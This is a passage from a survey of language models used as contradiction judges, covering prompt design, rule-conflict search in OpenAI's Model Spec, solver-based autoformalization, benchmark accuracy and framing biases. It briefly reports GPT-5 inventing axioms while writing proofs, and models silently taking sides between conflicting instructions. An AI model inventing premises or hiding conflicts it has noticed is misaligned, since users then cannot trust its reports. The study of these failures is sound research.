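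>
> [Criteria and definitions]
>
> [Statement A, its date and the surrounding paragraph]
>
> [Statement B, its date and the surrounding paragraph]
>
> First, write down what each statement is about and which time and conditions it covers. Next, try to describe a situation in which both are true, applying every exception in the text. If you can't find one, explain why.
>
> Then answer "contradiction", "no contradiction" or "unclear". If you answer "contradiction", copy the exact words in A and B that conflict.

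This wording is only a starting point, and users should test it on labelled pairs from their own documents. Later sections cover how to ask for a confidence number and the effects of negating the question or reordering its parts.

### Models often leave conflicts unmentioned

Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) found in *Silent Arbitration* that models working from two incompatible instructions usually don't point out the conflict. This is a reason to ask the judge about contradictions directly.

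Lee and colleagues gave five small and mid-sized models prompts that assigned two opposing roles with equal authority. In one prompt, the model was both a buyer who wants to pay as little as possible and a seller who wants the highest possible price. They used eight such pairs of roles, with 20 ordinary tasks for each. They also asked the models directly whether the two roles were compatible.

The models acknowledged the conflict in 72% of the direct checks, but only 22% of their ordinary answers stated that the roles were incompatible. Another 36% mentioned some tension, and 42% didn't mention a problem. Of all the ordinary answers, 45% took one side and 30% offered a compromise, though about a third of the compromises leaned towards one of the roles.

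Llama 3.1 8B had the largest gap, reporting the conflict in nearly all the direct checks but rarely while doing a task. An inability to detect the conflict can't explain that gap, so a prompt that only asks a model to summarise or apply a document is a poor way to find contradictions in it.

However, the 72% figure doesn't show how accurate the direct question is, because all eight pairs of roles were in conflict. A model that always answered "incompatible" would have scored 100%. The study also used another language model to label the answers, and it covered conflicting roles rather than conflicting statements of fact. Its results support asking the question directly, but measuring false alarms also requires compatible pairs.

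### Searching OpenAI's Model Spec for conflicting rules

The way someone asks the question also affects the number of false alarms. Xie and colleagues tested several approaches on the version of OpenAI's Model Spec published on 18 August 2026. Every section has one of five authority levels, and when rules from different levels conflict, the higher-level rule takes precedence, so they looked only for conflicts within a level. Two rules at the same level count as inconsistent if, in some possible situation, both apply and no behaviour satisfies both, even given the document's exceptions, examples and other guidance.

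One conflict they found concerns code. One rule forbids the model from changing parts of a text that the user didn't ask it to change. Under another, code meant for use should typically run without syntax errors. Suppose a user supplies code that contains a syntax error, asks for explanatory comments and wants only the code back. The model can either return code that won't run or make a change the user didn't ask for.

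The two rules are in different sections, which makes such a conflict hard to find by reading. Comparing every pair wouldn't be practical either, since the document's 405 rules form more than 80,000 pairs. Xie and colleagues' system, VeriSpec, first records when each rule applies and what it requires, along with any examples or exceptions needed to interpret it. It then groups rules from the same authority level by topic, which produced 32 groups of 5 to 26 rules. A judge, Claude Opus 5, checked each group five times.

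The judge could report a conflict only if it supplied three things:

- **A witness.** This is a specific situation in which both rules apply, such as the request for comments on broken code. Without one, a judge can report two rules that merely pull in different directions and would never apply together.
- **An argument that no behaviour satisfies both rules.** The judge has to consider whether some response would comply with both. Many apparent conflicts disappear at this step because the model could, for example, follow one rule and then the other.
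- **An argument that the context doesn't settle the matter.** The document may contain an exception or a worked example that shows which rule to follow. In the code example, nothing in the context gives either rule priority, and the user's request for code alone prevents the model from explaining the error.

A witness shows that two ordinary statements are compatible, but for two rules it shows only that both apply. It therefore supports a finding of conflict only together with the other two arguments.

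Two reviewers examined each report independently and discussed any on which they disagreed. Xie and colleagues compared VeriSpec with five simpler methods, all using the same model and five attempts:

| Method | Conflicts reported | Judged valid | Precision | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole document in one prompt | 16 | 0 | 0% | $4.92 |
| Whole document given to a coding agent | 9 | 0 | 0% | $27.66 |
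| Original text, one section at a time, with the three-part report | 10 | 1 | 10% | $58.64 |
| Extracted rules grouped by section, with the three-part report | 8 | 1 | 12.5% | $63.94 |
| Extracted rules grouped by topic, with a simple request to report conflicts | 221 | 3 | 1.4% | $47.46 |
| VeriSpec: extracted rules grouped by topic, with the three-part report | 13 | 5 | 38.5% | $55.62 |

The last two rows are the most useful comparison for someone writing a prompt, because the model saw the same rules and context in both. When Xie and colleagues asked only for conflicts, reviewers had to read 218 false alarms to find 3 valid cases. With the three-part report, reviewers read 8 false alarms and found 5 valid cases. The difference between 3 and 5 valid cases could easily be chance, but the drop in false alarms is too large to be chance.

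The three-part report wasn't enough by itself. When the judge saw one section at a time, it found only a conflict between two rules in the same section. Giving it the whole document didn't help either. The judge often identified tension between two passages but missed a nearby exception. In one false report, it treated permission to transform a text as conflicting with the rules on prohibited content, even though, according to the passage, the permission still applies to such content.

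The other four cases that the reviewers accepted are:

- Local law may require the model to leave something out and also forbid it from revealing the omission, but the Model Spec requires it to tell the user about legally required omissions.
- A user may ask for a fictional monologue in favour of slavery. One rule requires the model to state clearly that such violations of human rights are wrong, and another tells it not to impose an objective view on creative work.
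- A developer's software may need only the translation of a sentence that contains a false claim. One rule forbids comments in such output, and another requires the model to point out false premises.
- A parent who has put a child at risk may ask the model to say that they aren't a bad parent. One rule allows polite reassurance, and another forbids flattery.

The last case is debatable under Xie and colleagues' definition. The politeness rule permits the reassurance but doesn't require it, so a model that declines to give it breaks neither rule. There are only 13 reports, so if that case doesn't count, VeriSpec's precision falls from 38% to 31%.

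Nobody knows how many conflicts the Model Spec contains, so the share that VeriSpec found is unknown. It could have missed conflicts between rules in different topic groups, and it wasn't designed to find conflicts that arise only when three or more rules combine. Xie and colleagues sent all five cases to the Model Spec's developers, who responded positively and began discussing them internally. A later section covers other researchers' work, which looks for such conflicts by comparing how models behave.

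### Translating statements into logic

A language model can also translate the statements into formal logic, a step called autoformalization, so that a program called a solver can decide whether they can all be true at once. According to *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026), a survey of the field, solvers are reliable and explainable but need their input in a precise logical format.

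The three statements about height show the advantage. If L, J and S stand for the heights of Lincoln, Jones and Shorty, the translation is:

L > J, J > S, S > L

A solver can prove that no three numbers satisfy all of these. It can also return an "unsat core", a group of formulas that can't all be true, so an editor knows where to look. If the formulas are compatible, it can return values that satisfy them. It checks the whole set together, so it finds contradictions that pairwise checks miss. These guarantees apply only to the formulas, and a solver can't check whether the formulas match the original text.

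Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, used this method on 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine. They gave the model a fixed list of 85 variables, so that "alarm" meant the same thing in every formula. One of their illustrations is a rule that an alarm must activate if a bolus (a single dose of fluid) is active and the infused volume exceeds 400 mL. It becomes:

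(bolus active AND volume > 400) → alarm active

The solver found that all 64 requirements could hold together, but this check can miss the kind of conflict that Xie and colleagues looked for. "If the alarm sounds, stop the pump" and "If the alarm sounds, keep the pump running" are consistent as formulas, because both are true whenever the alarm is silent. To find the conflict, someone has to add the assumption that the alarm is sounding and run the solver again.

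Formulas can also blur the difference between what should happen and what does happen. The solver flagged a rule about what to do when a patient's venous pressure falls below a limit. Another requirement states that the pressure must stay well above that limit, so in the formulas the pressure could never fall that low and the rule was redundant. The rule is still useful on a real machine, because the pressure can fall when it shouldn't. Hall and Eiers sensibly treat such flags as a reason for an engineer to look again.

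### Where translation fails

*Draft-and-Prune* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of translation error. Some are easy to catch because the solver can't read the formula. The worse kind produces a formula that runs normally but has the wrong meaning, so the solver correctly solves a different problem from the one intended.

Ambiguity is one cause. Hall and Eiers had the model translate each requirement five times and used the solver to check whether the translations were equivalent, which they weren't for 12 of the 64 requirements. In an example about a temperature range of 33°C to 40°C, the translations differed on whether the endpoints were allowed. The solver identified these two values, and the model used them to rewrite the requirement more precisely. After such rewrites, the translations were equivalent for all 12 requirements.

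This is a good way to find vague wording, but it can't detect a misreading that all five translations share. Hall and Eiers also made 256 changes to requirements, such as changing a limit, and the resulting formula differed from the original in 249 cases. This shows that the translations were sensitive to changes in the text, but not how many real contradictions the system would find.

Permissions and exclusions are hard to translate into formal logic, even when they are short. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) tested how well models translate requirements into a logic that describes events over time. Under one requirement, only the user who started a call can talk, and the others can only listen. The models often translated only the part about the speaker or only the part about the listeners. Xie and colleagues kept the Model Spec in English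 partly because it relies on differences between "may", "should" and "must" that formal languages tend to lose.

Solvers also have trouble when the formulas leave out background knowledge. A solver will find "Everybody left the room" and "John is still in the room" compatible unless a formula states that "everybody" includes John and that people who left are no longer there. *Know Your Limits* (2026) found the same problem in legal reasoning. The solver often labelled a pair neutral where language models found an entailment, because the formulas lacked an assumption that the models had supplied.

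A model can supply those assumptions during translation, but it may also invent some. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026), models translated premises in one step and wrote proofs in another. GPT-5 made up axioms while writing the proofs, and comparing the two steps could reveal this. DeepSeek-R1 mistranslated the premises themselves, and a language model used as a judge missed this. An invented assumption can introduce a contradiction that isn't in the text being checked, while a missing one can hide a real contradiction.

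### Two studies of contradictions between a model's answers

Translation seems to work best on material that already has a clear logical structure. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan, 2026) introduces 390 short cases about matters such as scheduling and access control, each with several related questions. A model labelled each queried statement as entailed, contradicted or unknown. The system turned each answer into a formula, and a solver checked it against the case and the earlier answers. If there was a conflict, the solver identified the answers involved and the model revised them.

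With DeepSeek-R1, the share of question sets with fully consistent answers rose from 56% to 94%. Some increase was to be expected, because the system repaired the conflicts that the solver found and Salla and colleagues then used satisfiability to score the result. Accuracy, a more independent test, rose from 80% to 85%. A majority vote over 20 attempts gave a similar accuracy of 86%, but only 63% of the sets were consistent. In a manual check, between 91% and 95% of the translated answers were correct, depending on the type of case. Most errors involved extra variables or missing pieces of the answer.

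Moral advice is much harder to translate. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, asked three models about four moral dilemmas. They worded each dilemma in three ways for each of three ethical theories, so they could compare a model's three answers under the same theory. Gemini agents and human annotators translated the answers into modal logic, which has symbols for what is necessary, possible or obligatory.

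Nokhiz and colleagues report contradiction rates of up to 78%. That figure comes from one dilemma under one theory, where 7 of 9 pairs of answers conflicted. Across all the dilemmas, theories and models, their tables add up to 19 conflicts in 108 pairs, or about 18%.

Even some of those 19 are doubtful. The dilemma with the 78% rate is whether it is right to tell a woman with dementia, who keeps asking for her dead husband, that he is at the shop. Most readers would accept both of these two answers from Llama 3.1 8B: that it depends on motivations and consequences, and that it depends on weighing honesty against the need to protect her, while considering the long-term consequences.

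The translation turned "depends on" into the much stronger "if and only if". Nokhiz and colleagues then combined the two formulas and concluded that they didn't fully align, because one describes a fact and the other an obligation. But a solver would find the formulas compatible, since every part of both can be true at once. The pair must still be among the 19, because all three of Llama's pairs for that dilemma and theory counted as conflicts. Nokhiz and colleagues acknowledge that translation can lose nuance when an answer is ambiguous or hedged, and both of these answers were heavily hedged.

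## How often the verdicts are right

The accuracy of consistency judges depends heavily on the text they are given. In a November 2026 test, the best models labelled about 89% of one set of isolated sentence pairs correctly, while a model tested a month earlier missed 31% of the contradictions planted in documents of about 40 sentences. Results also go out of date quickly. Many published figures are for OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, and are now mostly of historical interest. None of the studies below tested the strongest models available at the end of 2026.

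### Isolated pairs of sentences

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, asked eight language models to assign one of the three usual labels to each of a series of pairs from older NLI test sets. Paid workers wrote one of these sets, MNLI, in much the same way as the photo-caption pairs described earlier. For another, ANLI, people deliberately wrote hypotheses that fooled strong models. Guessing would score about 33% on either set.

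| Model | MNLI | ANLI |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 32B | 89% | 62% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89% | 75% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 81% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74% | 58% |
| Grok 4.7 (reasons before answering) | 72% | 78% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 82% | 71% |
| RoBERTa (trained classifier) | 88% | 56% |

The MNLI scores are inflated because the hypotheses often contain wording that gives away the label, such as a negation in a contradiction. A program can therefore do well without comparing the sentences. To see how much this matters, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted every noun, which should make most pairs impossible to judge. Qwen3.8-27B's accuracy on MNLI fell from 89% to about 68%, where chance is 33%, so it kept 63% of its margin above chance. On ANLI, it kept only 29%. Every system that answered without reasoning first showed a similar gap between the two datasets.

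The models could also have memorised MNLI, since it has been online for years. To test this, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis made 368 new pairs from text written after 1 September 2026. When nouns were removed, all eight models kept more of their performance on new pairs written in MNLI's style than on new pairs written without the giveaway wording, so memorisation can't be the main explanation. ANLI is therefore probably the better guide to how a judge will do on unfamiliar text. Grok 4.7 had the highest score on ANLI, though it was tested on only 400 items per task.

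These scores cover all three labels, so they don't show how often a verdict of "contradiction" is right. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) examined this for Qwen3-4B, a small model, on the photo-caption pairs. The model's typical mistake was to label an entailment or a contradiction as neutral, and the pairs it labeled as contradictions were nearly always contradictory. So on short sentences, a small judge may miss contradictions more often than it reports false ones.

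### Conflicting facts in a short case

Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Solving versus Verifying*, planted contradictions in short descriptions of taxpayers. In one case, Alice and Bob file separately, and the altered version adds that they file jointly. The 108 altered versions covered marital status, filing status and the number of dependents. A person reviewed each one, and a later check removed eight that weren't real contradictions, such as "does not file jointly" next to "files separately".

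Six models received each case twice. In one prompt they had to calculate the tax, or return nothing if the facts didn't determine an answer. In the other they only had to decide whether the facts were complete and consistent. Four of the models (GPT-5 mini, Qwen3.7-Plus, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Kimi K2.5) calculated the tax correctly in about 90% or more of the unaltered cases. When asked to calculate the tax in the contradictory versions, they declined to answer at most 15% of the time and gave the same answer as for the unaltered case 63% to 76% of the time. When asked only to check the facts, they flagged 75% to 83% of the same contradictions.

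This is further evidence for asking about contradictions directly. It also shows that the models could detect most of the conflicts they had ignored. Sadowski and Chudziak recorded only the final answers, so it is unknown whether the models detected these conflicts while calculating. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), a benchmark of contradictions in chains of reasoning, leaves the same question to future work.

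The direct question raised few false alarms that reduced accuracy. If a program discarded the calculated answer whenever the check reported a contradiction, accuracy on unaltered cases fell by at most 5.1 percentage points for any of the six models. However, the check missed about a fifth of the contradictions, even though each was an outright conflict between two sentences in a short text.

### Contradictory sets of relations

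Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, tested a longer version of the problem about the heights of Lincoln, Jones and Shorty. They gave models a list of statements about an imaginary map, each giving how far east and north one object lies from another. The statements could not all be true. The models could either work out where one object lay relative to another or answer that the information was inconsistent.

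GPT-4o detected the inconsistency in 15% of 380 attempts. Among models trained to reason at length before answering, o1-mini detected it in 91%, o4-mini in 99% and DeepSeek-R1 in only 58%. DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason at length, detected it in 38%, and small models such as Llama 3 8B in as few as 9%.

Every list was contradictory, so the test didn't measure false alarms. The number 380 is also exactly the number of ordered pairs among 20 objects, the size of Lin and colleagues' other imaginary maps, so all the attempts may have used one list, with a different pair of objects in each question. If they did, these figures would show little about how results vary between lists.

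### One contradiction in a document

To judge a whole document, a model has to find the conflicting statements as well as compare them. ContraDoc, a widely used test, contains 449 news articles, Wikipedia articles and stories with one planted contradiction each, and 442 documents without one. The documents average 37.5 sentences. In January 2026, *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues) re-tested GPT-4o on ContraDoc using several prompting methods. In October, *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* used the same documents to test GPT-6 Sol and five "decision models", which return a label and a probability instead of text.

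| Judge | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, asked once | 76% | 40% | 68% |
| GPT-4o, majority vote over repeated runs | 79% | 30% | 75% |
| GPT-4o, asked to review its first answer | 67% | 14% | 76% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 69% | 13% | 78% |
| Perplexity's decision model | 55% | 5% | 75% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of contradictory documents that the judge flags and the share of consistent documents that it doesn't flag. Guessing gives 50%. GPT-6 Sol's balanced accuracy was hardly better than GPT-4o's when GPT-4o had a chance to review its answer. However, the prompts were different, and GPT-6 Sol had to answer without giving an explanation, so a better prompt might have raised its score.

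The October study defines logical inconsistency as claims or reasoning steps in the same response that contradict each other. Its prompt counts incompatible statements, a statement that contradicts an earlier one, and a conclusion that conflicts with its own premises. It excludes factual errors and unsupported claims. This is close to the strict standard, but not all the contradictions in ContraDoc are strict, which may explain many of the misses. GPT-6 Sol caught 90% of the contradictions that involved a negation or a number, 71% of those that changed an event or a fact, and 40% of those that changed someone's opinion or emotion. In an example of the emotional type from Tan and colleagues, a rescue team searches for a boy "worriedly" in one sentence and "happily" in another. Both could be true at different moments of the search, so a strict judge is arguably right not to flag such a pair.

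GPT-6 Sol caught 93% of the contradictions planted by inserting a sentence, but only 53% of those planted by rewriting an existing one. Rewriting a sentence probably leaves less in the document that conflicts with the new version.

A model can correctly flag a document as contradictory but quote the wrong sentences as evidence. Asked once, GPT-4o flagged 76% of the contradictory documents, but the sentences it quoted included the planted one in only 70% of those, or 54% of all the contradictory documents. Tan and colleagues raised the 54% to 57% by deleting the quoted sentences and asking again until the model found nothing more, then asking it to choose the truly inconsistent sentences from the combined list. This took about four additional requests per document.

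*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* also tested 755 chains of reasoning. Human annotators found a contradiction in 89 of them. GPT-6 Sol missed 63% of those and wrongly flagged 7% of the rest. Its balanced accuracy was 84% on arithmetic problems but between 48% and 61% on the other three kinds of reasoning, which is close to guessing. The annotators were also asked to mark incoherent reasoning, so their labels covered more than the definition in the prompt. Across documents and reasoning chains together, GPT-6 Sol's balanced accuracy was 77.1%. Perplexity's model reached 73.3%, and the other four decision models scored between 58% and 69%.

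Planted contradictions may be easier or harder to detect than real ones. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) planted contradictions in scientific papers and manually checked 50 that GPT-4.1 had written. Only 8% sounded obviously machine-written, but the paper warns that planted contradictions may not resemble genuine mistakes, even when a person inserts them.

### Conflicts between retrieved passages

Many chatbots search a collection of documents and answer from the passages they find. If the passages disagree, the answer may depend on which one the chatbot follows, so a judge can first check the passages for contradictions.

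*Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (Gokul, Tenneti and Nakkiran, 2025) tested how well models that are now old detect contradictions. With a simple prompt, Claude 3 Sonnet was right 90% of the time when it flagged a contradiction, but it caught only 30% of the contradictions present. Asking it to reason step by step improved its combined score for precision and sensitivity by 31%, but the same request made Llama 3.3 70B worse.

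Gokul and colleagues' test included contradictions that appear only when three documents are read together. Two annotators found just 17 of the 40 they were shown. Gokul and colleagues attribute this to how subtle the contradictions are, but some may not have been contradictions. In the published example, two documents describe David C as a passionate painter and a third says he devotes all his time to a single pursuit. All three can be true if the pursuit is painting.

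More recent models do much better on a different test of conflicting evidence. In *ConflictScore* (June 2026), GPT-5.4-mini caught 90% of the conflicts, and 97% of its flags were right. Claude Haiku 4.5 had almost the same scores. The share of conflicts GPT-5.4-mini caught ranged from 82% to 97% across the test's five datasets. On the dataset where it caught 97%, it also wrongly flagged 14% of the cases without a conflict, compared with about 4% overall.

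These small, inexpensive models did better here than GPT-6 Sol did on ContraDoc, but that doesn't make them better judges. The passages in such tests usually address the same question, so it is clear what to compare, whereas in ContraDoc the judge has to find the conflicting statements without any hint of where they are.

### Searching all of Wikipedia

Semnani and colleagues asked whether anything else in the English Wikipedia contradicts a given fact from it, a task they call corpus-level inconsistency detection. A fact counts as consistent only if no other passage contradicts it, so a judge can't stop searching when it finds support. For example, one article states that François de Bourbon-Montpensier received the title of Duke of Châtellerault in 1515, but a table elsewhere dates the title to 1492, the year he was born. A fact-checker that stopped after finding the article would have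 accepted the 1515 date and never seen the table.

To check a fact, the assistant CLAIRE searches for related passages, checks whether any contradict it, and uses the results to choose the next search, for up to ten steps. It can also look up background on people or places with similar names, and get explanations of technical terms from a language model. It then gives the fact an inconsistency score.

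Eight experienced Wikipedia editors each spent 30 minutes looking for inconsistencies in one article with CLAIRE and 30 minutes on another article with any other tools they wanted. They found 64.7% more inconsistencies with CLAIRE. Because the editors made the decisions, the trial shows that CLAIRE is useful for finding possible inconsistencies, but it doesn't measure how accurate CLAIRE's own verdicts are.

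To test the verdicts, Semnani and colleagues built a dataset called WikiCollide. They took 10,000 short blocks of text from important articles and had GPT-4o split them into 89,300 facts. Most facts contradict nothing, so to avoid wasted labelling they used a simple search and a language model to remove facts with no sign of a contradiction, which left 1,880. Annotators then removed facts that GPT-4o had extracted badly and labelled the remaining 955, of which 331 (34.7%) were inconsistent. The annotators saw the passages CLAIRE had found, its background notes, and an argument for each answer.

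The label "inconsistent" is more certain than "consistent", because every inconsistent fact has a passage that contradicts it. Annotators labelled a fact consistent after reviewing 21 passages on average and finding no contradiction, but one could exist elsewhere. Since CLAIRE supplied the evidence, annotators would often have labelled a fact consistent when CLAIRE missed the contradiction, which could inflate CLAIRE's score.

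Of the inconsistencies, 54.7% were about numbers, and many of those were off by one, often in a date. Direct or implied logical contradictions made up 17.5%, and different definitions of a term 10.6%. The rest involved time, place, names or categories.

On the test set, CLAIRE with GPT-4o reached an AUROC of 75.1%, where guessing would give 50%. Its more elaborate search helped only a little, since searching once and judging all the passages together scored 73.0%, and judging each passage separately scored 72.2%. CLAIRE's accuracy was 69.3%, while calling every fact consistent would have scored 59.0%. The test was deliberately hard, because the filter had removed most of the facts that are easy to judge.

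Semnani and colleagues describe several common kinds of false alarm:

- **Same names.** All the systems confused different people, places or things that share a name.
- **Rounding.** They flagged small differences that came only from how precisely each article gave a number.
- **Different dates.** They compared facts from different periods when the extracted fact didn't include a date.
- **Belief against fact.** "Alice believes Earth is flat" and "Bob believes Earth is round" could be flagged as a contradiction, although people can disagree. The systems sometimes confused intentions with actions as well.
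- **Translation.** They treated the Japanese album title "DoriMusu 1" and its English version "Dreams 1" as different.
- **Scholarly disagreement.** They treated competing interpretations of history, or changes in scientific classification, as errors.

CLAIRE also checked 700 facts chosen at random from Wikipedia. It flagged 44, and people confirmed that 23 of them were inconsistent. This gives the estimate that at least 3.3% of Wikipedia's facts contradict another one. The 99% confidence interval is 1.6% to 5.0%, or 38 million to 122 million facts. The true figure could be higher, because people didn't check the 656 unflagged facts in the same way.

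### When contradictions are rare, most flags can be wrong

About half of ContraDoc's documents contain a contradiction, which is far more than in most real collections. Suppose a judge reads 1,000 documents, of which 50 (5%) are contradictory, and has the error rates that GPT-4o had on ContraDoc with majority voting, which were a sensitivity of 0.787 and a false-positive rate of 0.297:

- It flags 0.787 × 50 = 39 contradictory documents.
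- It also flags 0.297 × 950 = 282 consistent documents.
- It flags 321 documents in total, or about 32%, and only 39 / 321 = 12% of the flags are right.

On ContraDoc itself, 72% of the same judge's flags were right. Here are the same calculations for some of the 2026 results:

| Judge and test | Contradictions caught (of 50) | False alarms (of 950) | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
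| GPT-4o with majority voting, ContraDoc | 39 | 282 | 12% |
| GPT-6 Sol, ContraDoc | 35 | 124 | 22% |
| Perplexity's decision model, ContraDoc | 28 | 48 | 37% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, conflicting evidence | 45 | 36 | 56% |

When contradictions are this rare, the share of flags that are right depends much more on the false-positive rate than on sensitivity. If GPT-4o had caught all 50 contradictions with the same number of false positives, only 15% of its flags would have been right. Halving its false positives instead would have raised the share to 22%. A judge with GPT-6 Sol's sensitivity would need a false-positive rate of 3.6% or less for at least half of its flags to be right. Perplexity's model has a lower balanced accuracy than GPT-6 Sol, but someone who has to read every flag might still prefer it if they can accept missing nearly half of the contradictions.

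A judge may raise fewer false alarms on a real collection than on closely matched test items. In the random sample from Wikipedia, 23 of CLAIRE's 44 flags (52%) were right, even though contradictions were rare. The other 21 were false alarms among at most 677 consistent facts, a false-positive rate of about 3%. By comparison, reviewers accepted 38% of the conflicts that VeriSpec reported in the Model Spec.

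These examples suggest that a user shouldn't rely on the precision measured on a benchmark, or even on a precision calculated from the benchmark's error rates. It's better to run the judge on a few hundred items from the real collection and check every flag. This measures precision directly, but it doesn't show which contradictions the judge missed. A later section discusses missed contradictions in privacy policies.

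### Which errors better reasoning can fix

Reasoning at length helps most when the judge has all the information it needs but must combine several pieces of it. The imaginary maps are the clearest case. Lin and colleagues also gave models consistent lists of the same kind, and GPT-4o got about 73% of the resulting east–west and north–south relations wrong. A model that can't work out where the objects are is unlikely to notice that a list is impossible. The two models that nearly always noticed the inconsistency got far fewer relations wrong, about 6% for o1-mini and at most 3% for o4-mini. DeepSeek-R1 was in between on both tasks, with about 26% of the relations wrong and 58% of the inconsistencies noticed.

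Reasoning didn't help much in the tax cases when the prompt didn't ask for contradictions. The four models that ignored most of the contradictions while calculating the tax were all reasoning models. They found most of them only when the prompt told them to look.

The Wikipedia results show less benefit from reasoning. On the validation set, CLAIRE was 76.3% accurate with o3-mini, a reasoning model, and 76.5% accurate with GPT-4o. Its AUROC was much lower with o3-mini, at 68.1% compared with 80.9%, partly because o3-mini gave nearly every fact a score close to 0 or 1, which makes it hard to rank the borderline facts. Both models are old, so a current one might do better. But many of CLAIRE's false alarms came from missing information. If two articles mention a John Smith and neither gives a birth date or an occupation, the judge needs another passage to tell whether they mean the same person,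 however well it reasons.

Other studies also suggest that missing context causes many errors. GPT-5 did far better on conversations when it saw the full dialogue. Missing context may explain many of GPT-4o's false alarms on pairs from different legal documents. Two people who labelled such pairs for Mantravadi and colleagues agreed on 95% of them (kappa 0.83), so vague labels are unlikely to explain all those false alarms.

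Some errors remain even when the judge has the full text and clear instructions. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether four large models of the time could list everything in a summary that its source didn't support, which is a broader task than finding contradictions. Reasoning improved the results, but the models often reported omissions, although they were told to check only what the summary included. They also tended to accept claims that were true but absent from the source. A consistency judge could make both mistakes, by treating an omission as a contradiction or by relying on what it already knows instead of what the two statements mean.

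## Biases that change the verdict

A judge can give different verdicts on the same two statements because someone reworded the question, swapped the statements or added a note about who wrote them. Such an effect is a bias if it pushes verdicts in one direction for reasons unrelated to whether the statements are compatible. Most research on these biases concerns judges that score an answer or choose the better of two. Much less concerns consistency, so many of the results below suggest biases to test for in a consistency judge but don't show that it has them.

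Nearly all the tests work the same way. The judge labels a set of pairs, someone changes one thing that shouldn't matter, and the judge labels the pairs again. Some verdicts would have changed anyway, because models can answer differently when they receive the same prompt twice. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested seven language models and eight decision models for nine kinds of bias, and subtracted this random variation:

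excess = share of verdicts that change after the edit − share that change when the same prompt is repeated

If swapping the statements changes 24 of 200 verdicts (12%) and repeating the prompt changes 10 (5%), swapping accounts for an excess of 7 percentage points. With only 200 pairs, that figure is uncertain by about 5 points either way. Lukassen and colleagues report a bias only when the lower end of the 95% interval is above 5 points, so this result wouldn't qualify.

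### "Do these contradict?" and "Can both be true?"

Under the strict standard, these two questions should always get opposite answers. A judge that leans towards "no" will miss contradictions on the first question and raise false alarms on the second. A judge that leans towards "yes" will do the reverse. *When Wording Steers the Evaluation* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of dependence on phrasing "framing bias".

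Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, reported that models lean towards answering "no" in English, although he had expected them to agree too readily, as people do in surveys. He gave five models about 3,400 English questions on legal texts, including two NLI tasks on contracts. When the questions offered two named options, GPT-4o chose the second 1,265 times. When Braun reworded them as yes-or-no questions, with "no" equivalent to the second option, GPT-4o answered "no" 2,145 times. The count rose for all five models, by between 31% and 203%. He found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

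Braun's counts don't support his conclusion that the models favour "no" whether it means agreeing or disagreeing. Two of his prompts ask opposite questions, such as "Do you agree that this sentence is a definition?" and "Do you disagree that this sentence is a definition?" A model with no preference for "yes" or "no" would answer "no" to exactly one question in each pair, so its "no" answers across the two prompts would total 3,394, the number of English questions.

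| Model | "No" to "Do you agree…?" | "No" to "Do you disagree…?" | Total (3,394 if no lean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,115 | 1,390 | 2,505 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1,978 | 734 | 2,712 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 837 | 1,605 | 2,442 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2,105 | 269 | 2,374 |
| GPT-4o | 1,977 | 1,476 | 3,453 |

Four of the five models answered "yes" too often, while GPT-4o answered "no" slightly too often. The rise that Braun measured may come partly from the order of the options in the questions that named them. In those questions, the option that later became "yes" always came first. If the models favoured the first option, they would have chosen the second too rarely there.

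In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) asked 29 models questions such as whether it follows that someone "might" be at a party if they will "probably" be there. Most models favoured one answer regardless of the logic, some "yes" and others "no". Hasan and colleagues scored each model by the lower of its accuracies on questions where "yes" is right and questions where "no" is right, so a model that always answers "yes" scores 0 even though it may get half the questions right. Only 9 of the 29 models beat chance. The equivalent score for a consistency judge is the lower of its sensitivity and the share of compatible pairs it leaves unflagged.

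Moral questions can produce the same pattern. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) asked 16 models whether they agreed with proposals such as "They should do this" and "They should not do this". Four small models disagreed with the first kind 76% of the time and with the second 77%. Someone who thinks the action is optional could coherently reject both, but only 1 of the 198 hand-coded responses expressed that view. Larger commercial models were mostly more stable. The version of Grok 4.1 that reasons before answering was 57% less sensitive to the framing than the version that doesn't.

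*The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording* (2026) describes such effects in moral dilemmas with a short formula:

P = σ((θ ± m) / s)

P is the chance of a given answer, θ is the model's underlying leaning on the dilemma, m is the push from the framing, and s is how decisive the model is. The function σ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. It is steepest in the middle, so the same push changes more answers when the leaning is weak. If consistency judges behave similarly, changing the wording will mostly affect borderline pairs.

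None of these experiments used both consistency questions with the same judge, but the test is easy to run. A researcher can ask the judge "Do these statements contradict each other?" and "Can both statements be true?" about every pair in a sample, in separate conversations. If the judge answers "no" to both questions much more often than it answers "yes" to both, it leans towards "no".

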